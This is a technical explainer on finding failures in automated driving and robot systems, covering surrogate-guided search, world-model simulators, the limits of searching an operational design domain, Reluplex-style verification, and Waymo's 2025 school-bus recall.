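For the shuttle, suppose ten nearby scenarios have an average predicted danger of 0.50 and an average proxy score of 0.40, while 90 more have an average proxy score of 0.60. If Cov/Var is 0.5, *β* is 0.45 and the estimate rises to 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.59. This is above a threshold of 0.55, so the candidate is kept. If the proxy and the predictions were unrelated, *β* would be 0 and the proxy would not affect the estimate.

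The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction *k*/(*n* + *k*) × *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores. In the shuttle example, a correlation of 0.5 would remove about 22% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 only 2%. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not remove the surrogate's bias. If the surrogate has learned something false about wet evenings, a good simulator may not correct the error.

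The paper reports that its method found up to twice as many failures as the methods it was compared with, but how much the proxy helped varied. In one task, the target was a detector's performance on real street photographs, and the proxy was its performance on synthetic copies of them. The correlation between the two was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of selected tests that exposed a failure from 14% to 24%. Leaving out the search for novelty in step 2 and the grouping in step 4 raised the share to 32%, but the failures were much more alike.

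In another task, the proxy was a planner's offline score and the target was the planner's behaviour in a closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the two was only about 0.15. The method found failures in 32% of its tests with the proxy and 35% without it, although the failures found with the proxy were slightly more varied. Random choice found failures in 21% to 23% of tests.

Only one of the four tasks used a physical robot as the target. A four-legged robot had to walk at commanded speeds, with 30 tests in each of two repetitions. About 60% of the tests produced a failure and 20% produced a severe one, compared with 50% and none for BAMS, an earlier method. But the robot walked inside a pen of cardboard boxes, and the failures occurred when it came near a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. So although these failures happened on a real robot, they seem to be due more to the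 pen than to a fault in the robot.

### Learned world models as test beds

Since 2025, developers have increasingly tested driving systems inside *world models*, networks that learn from recordings to generate what a vehicle's cameras would see next. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the driving system plans a path from generated images, the simulator moves the car accordingly, and the world model generates the next images from the new position. These images can look far more natural than a game engine's, but appearance is a poor guide to usefulness. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a traffic model with a high realism score may still be a bad environment for training a driving system. For *X-World*, the evidence of benefit on the road consists of favourable impressions from the company's own test drivers.

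*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares how six versions of the car maker's driving system performed in the world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both, for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one measure counts failures and the other rewards good driving. This is better evidence than impressions, but with only six versions, chance could have strongly affected the results. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.1. Xiaomi also made the measurements itself and reported them for two kinds of failure, as examples.

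A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but it does not show that a particular simulated collision would happen on the road, or how often collisions would occur. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real success on four tasks for robot arms, but the robots did slightly better in the simulator. The 20 starting positions for each task came from the world model's training distribution, where agreement should be easiest.

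It can also be hard to tell whether the planner or the world model caused a generated collision. *WorldLens* (2025) runs a planner inside a world model until the planner reaches its destination, hits something or leaves the road, and uses the result to grade the world model. A developer testing the planner would count the same collision as a planner failure.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more direct check. When the simulation re-rendered real camera frames, the planner's intended position four seconds ahead moved by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. This agreement is close, but the planner makes a new plan about every half second, so a 1% disagreement would change roughly one decision per minute. The check covers only single frames of scenes that a camera had already recorded, not the scenes that the world model generates as the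 car drives on.

The shuttle's engineers could apply the same check to a condition they worry about by re-rendering their recordings of dark-clothed pedestrians on wet evenings and running the detector on both versions. If the detector missed 40% of the people in the originals but only 10% in the copies, the world model would be making these pedestrians easier to detect. Finding no failures in its simulated rain would then be very little evidence that the detector works in real rain.

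## How completely can an operational design domain be searched?

A search of simulated rain may find no failures because the shuttle's detector works in rain, because the simulated rain is easier than real rain, or because the search never reached the conditions in which the detector fails. Engineers would like a tool that searches the whole domain and reports every failure region, which would rule out the last explanation. According to Houben and colleagues, people can control the corner cases they construct or re-enact by hand, but a broad and systematic search needs extensive automation. Automation removes only some of the several difficulties in searching the whole domain.

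### More situations than tests

The shuttle's six attributes gave 1,296 cells but left out fog, glare, dirt on the lens and much else. Ten more attributes with three values each would raise the number to 1,296 × 3¹⁰, or about 77 million. Covering arrays keep the number of tests manageable by leaving most of the larger combinations untested.

Even a test in every cell would not be a complete search. Two pictures in the same cell, both showing a dark-coated woman at a crossing in heavy rain at dusk, can differ in her posture, the reflections around her and the noise on every pixel. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 grey levels. Most are meaningless noise, but nobody can list all the ones that show a wet evening.

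Testers therefore have to assume some smoothness. The National Academies describe this informally as the assumption that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. For example, if the detector finds a pedestrian when the picture's average brightness is 40 and again when it is 60, testers assume that it also finds her at 50. Neural networks can violate this assumption badly. The National Academies report that researchers have not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard test in which an attacker may change a picture slightly. Ordinary weather should trigger such failures far less often than an attacker who searches for them, but a tester who has only sampled a cell can't rule them out.

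When a search finds no failures, the conclusions engineers can draw depend on how the program chose its tests. Independent random tests under service conditions put an upper limit on the failure rate. A program that darkens images until the detector errs gives no such limit, because its tests are not a representative sample. If such a program suffers from mode collapse, it may run all its tests near a single failure.

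The engineers can test the search program on a detector with a known failure. For example, they could run it on the old detector, which misses four in ten people in dark clothes on wet evenings, without giving it any hint about rain or clothing. If the program doesn't find that region, its failure to find one in the new detector means very little. If it does, the engineers have some reason to trust it with regions of similar size. The test provides only limited reassurance, because somebody was already able to find this region, and undiscovered ones may be harder to find.

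### Conditions missing from the description

A search based on a list of conditions cannot deliberately test a condition that nobody listed. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that longer lists will not solve this. People describe a domain in terms such as weather and road layout, while a network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions it handles need not match any human category. In their example, the object detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. Few engineers would think to list murals, and even if they did, the next error might come from something else they had not listed, such as an advertisement.

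Ryan and McDermid also cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The automated test car kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost its information about the person's path. Any list of road users would include pedestrians and bicycles, but someone walking beside a bicycle is easier to leave out.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the written domain to design the model, then examining the trained model to find out which conditions it actually handles. Engineers would retrain it only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid admit they are unsure how feasible this is. Examining the model would itself be a search, with the same shortage of tests, and someone would have to translate the results into conditions that a safety engineer can use. Still, they seem right to treat the written domain as a hypothesis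 about where the model works. For instance, they warn against assuming that fog is hard for a network because it is hard for people.

A novelty monitor could in principle detect unlisted conditions while the shuttle is driving, but the National Academies explain that this is unreliable because a network learns to represent only the aspects of a picture that help with its training task. If everyone in the training pictures stands upright, the shuttle's detector may not have learned to represent posture. A crouching person could then produce much the same internal numbers as a familiar object, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

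An unattended search also needs a test oracle, which determines the correct output for each input. If the search generates an image of a pedestrian reflected in a wet shop window, for example, it may be unclear whether the detector should draw a box around the reflection. The program can discard such images, which leaves a gap in the search, or send them to a person, which limits the search to that person's pace.

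### Searching again after retraining

Some corner cases are specific to a network's design, while the possible inputs depend on the domain, so Houben and colleagues conclude that a search has to consider the model and its input together. Retraining the detector therefore creates a new search problem, even if the domain has not changed.

Suppose retraining enables the detector to find 30 of the 40 people it used to miss on wet evenings, but it now misses 30 people at noon whom it used to find. It still misses 100 of the 10,000 people overall. Engineers who rerun only the 40 old failures will see 75% of them fixed but won't see the 30 new failures.

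The engineers can reuse the labelled pictures and rerun the whole test set with little effort, but the old results may not apply to the new detector. Any pictures they added to the training set are no longer independent tests. The altered pictures that fooled the old detector are also a biased sample for testing the new one, because a program selected them to target the old detector's weaknesses.

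Ryan and McDermid point out that when the conditions a model handles change substantially, engineers must also revise the safety measures around it, including the system's design. They give this as one reason to retrain less often. For example, slowing a bus on wet evenings helps little if the model now fails at noon instead. Houben and colleagues suggest investigating whether engineers could divide the inputs in a way that suits the model, which might make each new search easier.

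### Proving that a network meets a requirement

One method, *formal verification*, can be exhaustive because it calculates what a network can output for a whole range of inputs at once, rather than trying them individually. Its best-known success with neural networks was with a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's networks have five inputs, which describe the relative position and the speeds of two aircraft. If each input has a minimum and a maximum, the possible inputs fill a five-dimensional box. A requirement might be that the network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and slow.

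A simple verification program works as follows:

1. It takes a box of inputs and calculates bounds on the network's output.
2. If every output within the bounds meets the requirement, the program has proved the requirement for this box.
3. Otherwise, it tries an input from the box. If the output breaks the requirement, the program has refuted it and can show the engineer a counterexample.
4. If neither happens, it splits the box in two and starts again with each part.

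An invented network with one input is small enough to check by hand. It sets the shuttle's speed between two stops that are 200 metres apart. The input *x* is the distance from the first stop in hundreds of metres, from 0 to 2. The network has two *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)

speed in km/h = 20*h*₁ − 40*h*₂

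The speed must never exceed 25 km/h. For each range of positions, the program gets an upper bound by combining the largest possible *h*₁ with the smallest possible *h*₂. In step 3, it tries the middle of the range.

| Range of *x* | Largest *h*₁ | Smallest *h*₂ | Upper bound on speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | Split |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | Split |
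| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 30 | Split |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | Proved |
| 1 to 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 25 | Proved |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 20 | Proved |

The four proved ranges cover every position between the stops, including infinitely many that no test drive would sample. The first bound was too high because *h*₁ is largest at the second stop and *h*₂ is smallest near the first, so these extremes never occur at the same position. Smaller ranges reduce this error. If the limit were 15 km/h, the program would refute the requirement at once, since the speed at *x* = 1 is 20 km/h.

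Splitting the input ranges takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for a million pixels gives 2^1,000,000.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) instead splits the problem into cases according to what each unit does. In each case, every unit either passes on its input or gives zero, so the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. In the example, *h*₁ always equals *x*, so only *h*₂ has two cases. The speed is 20*x* up to the halfway point and 40 − 20*x* after it, and the maximum in each case is 20 km/h. But *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a later paper on the same project, identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle.

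Reluplex therefore delays splitting for as long as it can. It searches for a violation, at first allowing a unit's output not to match its input. For the shuttle, it might try *x* = 1.5 with *h*₂ = 0, which gives 30 km/h. But *h*₂ should be 0.5 at that position, and correcting it lowers the speed to 10 km/h, so this is not a violation. Reluplex keeps making such corrections and splits a unit into its two cases only if they neither find a violation nor rule one out.

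*DeepSafe* (2017) calls Reluplex sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are valid and that, given enough time, it will prove or refute any requirement it can express. Katz and colleagues used the ACAS Xu prototype to show that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

Such a proof is much stronger than a search that finds no failures, but it covers only the network's response to its inputs. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the aircraft may collide even though the network responds as proved.

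### Why camera images resist verification

For the shuttle's detector, the requirement would be something like "if the picture contains a pedestrian, draw a box around the pedestrian". A verification program needs this as a formula over pixels, but if the engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the detector. The National Academies say it is unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car, and pedestrians are no easier to specify.

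Setting a range for each pixel does not help, because ranges wide enough to include every image of a wet evening would also include images of empty streets and random noise, where the model should not draw a box.

A program can start from one labelled picture and try to prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. The size is often measured as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Darkening a million pixels by 10 grey levels each is a change of 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000. A proof for changes up to 500 would therefore cover uniform darkening of only half a grey level, far less than the difference between noon and dusk.

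The National Academies describe the changes these methods can handle as highly restrictive. They also reported in 2025 that the methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It still cites the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks.

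The engineers could make the problem smaller by describing a change with a single number, such as a factor between 0.5 and 1 that multiplies every pixel of one recorded picture. If the detector were small enough, a program could split the factor's range the way it split the range of positions in the speed example. The proof would apply to this picture and this kind of darkening, but not to the next pedestrian or to a real dusk, which also changes shadows and reflections.

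### Waymo's recall over school buses

Manufacturers cannot prove the behaviour of a whole automated car in this way, so some failures are found only in service. In December 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then passed it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo says that its software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It says that its cars began illegally passing school buses only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Testing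 the features or the predictions separately could easily have missed this.

The failures almost certainly occurred inside the operational design domain, because the cars were in ordinary driverless service on public roads and Waymo had designed the software to deal with school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether each car had been within its domain, but the recall filing does not address this.

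The first known event was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo noticed it through field monitoring but only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October, its engineers investigated why such events were increasing and found the cause. By then other people had noticed too. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a bus near students who were getting off, also on 22 September. It is unclear from the two filings whether this was the same event. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an email to Waymo from Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office.

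NHTSA also noted that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Those miles came before the August release, so they did not test the new predictions together with the old features.

The recall filing contains nothing about tests before the August release. Waymo may have tested encounters with school buses and seen no failure, or it may not have tested the relevant encounters. NHTSA asked for every related test and simulation. One suitable test would have been to search for simulated encounters that only the new release handled wrongly. Lee and colleagues ran a similar search on two aircraft warning systems.

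The filing says Waymo released the repair after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the validation. Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. Carrier Management (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin district reporting five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the final version.

That explanation does not fit an incident on 12 January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The board had not yet determined the cause when it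 published this account in March. Searching the driving software alone could not have found the assistant's mistake, which also shows that a person is not always a reliable test oracle.

There may also have been other causes. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. She does not give their dates, but the recall's explanation would not cover any that occurred before the August release.

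The Austin district had asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, which would have narrowed the domain by time of day. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., so the cars were evidently still running at those hours. Waymo did narrow the domain after other failures. When a car drove into a flooded section of road in April 2026, the company tightened its bad-weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It also restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of failures around construction zones, according to a later NHTSA recall filing.

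In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March. The company has said that its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 a week, 20 school weeks would give 40,000 encounters, and if none involved a violation, the failure rate would be below about one in 13,000 with 95% confidence. But this calculation treats the encounters as independent and assumes that every violation leads to a citation. The first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one.
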